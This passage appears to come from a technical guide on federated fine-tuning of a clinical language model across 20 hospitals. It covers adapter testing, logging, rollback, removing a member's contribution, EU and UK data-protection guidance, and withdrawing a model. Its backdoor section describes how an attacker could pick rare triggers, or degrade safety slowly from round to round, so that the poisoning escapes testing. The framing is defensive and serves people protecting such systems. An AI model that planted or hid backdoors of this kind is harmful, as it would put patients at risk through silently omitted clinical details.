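After every round, the coordinator should test the new adapter on dangerous requests, ordinary clinical tasks and notes in which an omission could harm a patient. If the model responds safely to about 90% of 400 dangerous requests, chance alone moves that score by about 1.5 points, so the coordinator should investigate a drop of 5 points. To catch an attacker who lowers the score by only half a point per round, the coordinator should also compare each adapter with the one from ten rounds before. The coordinator should keep some of the tests secret from the hospitals.

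The hospitals should set the release threshold before they see any results. If the model makes no serious omissions in 3,000 test summaries, the true rate for similar notes is probably below 0.1%. Even so, 100,000 summaries could contain nearly 100 serious omissions, so the hospitals have to decide whether doctors will check every summary.

GovTech Singapore recommends logging who took part, when each round started and ended, which settings applied, whether secure aggregation and differential privacy were on, who dropped out, and where the checkpoints are. The hospitals should add the test results and the probe's scores. Keeping the adapter from each of the 100 rounds takes only 1.4 GB in total and lets them return to any earlier version. They should practise a rollback before release, including replacing the copies in use at all 20 hospitals.

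### Why a backdoor can pass every test

The omission rate of 0.1% applies to notes that resemble the test notes. A backdoor responds to a trigger that the attacker chose because it is unlikely to appear in tests, so thousands of clean results are almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 2 quadrillion three-token sequences. At a million prompts per second, testing them all would take about 66 years. Triggers can also be longer, or consist of a writing style or a combination of diagnoses. Each might work only with certain requests. The tester also has to recognise the bad answer, and a summary that leaves out one allergy looks normal to anyone who does not compare it with the original note.

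Measures that do not depend on finding the trigger are therefore still useful when a test finds nothing. The hospitals can check the sources of their training text, limit each member's influence, and have a separate program compare the allergies in each note with those in its summary.

### Removing one hospital's contribution

Suppose the hospitals learn after round 100 that one member had no right to use its notes. Subtracting that member's updates from the adapter does not undo its influence, because the other hospitals trained on weights those updates had already changed.

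In a small example, the model is a single number that starts at 0. In each round, hospital A moves it halfway towards 10, hospital B moves it halfway towards 0, and the coordinator averages the two changes.

| Round | A's change | B's change | Model after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | +3.75 | −1.25 | 3.75 |

A's changes add up to 8.75, or 4.375 after averaging. Subtracting this from 3.75 leaves −0.625, but the model would have stayed at 0 if B had trained alone. The difference is B's reaction to A, which subtraction does not remove.

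*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, describes using records of a client's weight changes to remove that client's contribution without full retraining. Keeping these records conflicts with privacy, because the coordinator would have to store the individual updates that secure aggregation hides and the enclave deletes. The stored updates would also be a target for future inversion attacks.

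The reliable way to remove a hospital's influence is to return to the last adapter from before it joined and retrain without it. In a 100-round run, the other hospitals repeat 40 rounds if it joined in round 61, or all 100 if it was there from the start. Each repeated round also uses their patients' data a second time, which raises those patients' total epsilon if anyone has kept the first model.

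Removing one patient without retraining is easier to justify, because differential privacy already limits how much the model depends on that patient. But at an epsilon of 5.3 the limit is loose, and a regulator might not accept it as deletion.

### Who answers for the updates

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote its 2025 guide to federated learning with the Spanish data protection agency. The guide leaves it to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, to assess case by case whether updates contain any. When the system is first designed, the controller should ask whether someone could extract information about an individual from the updates. The finished model needs the same assessment. According to the guide, reconstruction is difficult in most cases, but safeguards must be in place if it is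 possible. A hospital that keeps the notes on site still needs a legal basis and must still inform patients and secure their data.

The guide is not a policy position of the Supervisor, and it does not cover whether the 20 hospitals would be joint controllers. In the UK, RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) gives similar advice from a regulator's perspective. It recommends assessing what an attacker could learn from single updates and from changes over time, and adding other protections if updates could identify people.

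Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, argue that clients and servers share legal responsibility under the EU AI Act because they build the model together. The hospitals' contract should therefore state who assesses the updates, who reports a breach and who pays for retraining.

If one hospital processes its training data unlawfully, all 20 members could be affected. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* summarises an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities. Under the opinion, when an organisation trains a model on unlawfully processed data and then uses it, authorities can fine the organisation or require it to delete data. An organisation that uses someone else's model must check that the model was developed lawfully. Each hospital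 would therefore need evidence that the other 19 members processed their data lawfully, even though it cannot inspect that data.

### Stopping or withdrawing a model

The consortium can give one person the authority to halt training and withdraw the model. The coordinator can revoke certificates and stop sending adapters, and the contract can require every hospital to delete its copies. The consortium cannot verify deletion, but it knows which 20 organisations to ask and can take them to court.

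In an open data-parallel run, the organisers can stop combining updates and take the model off their site, but they cannot withdraw it from participants who hold the full weights. Anyone with a copy can continue training it elsewhere. If someone later finds a backdoor, the organisers can only warn people and publish a repaired version.

A pipeline run is easier to stop as long as no one has collected all the stages. Pluralis, for example, could let its contributors' credentials expire, leaving them with separate pieces of the model. The same control lets the company end a project to which hundreds of people have contributed. The organisers lose that control once they publish the full weights.
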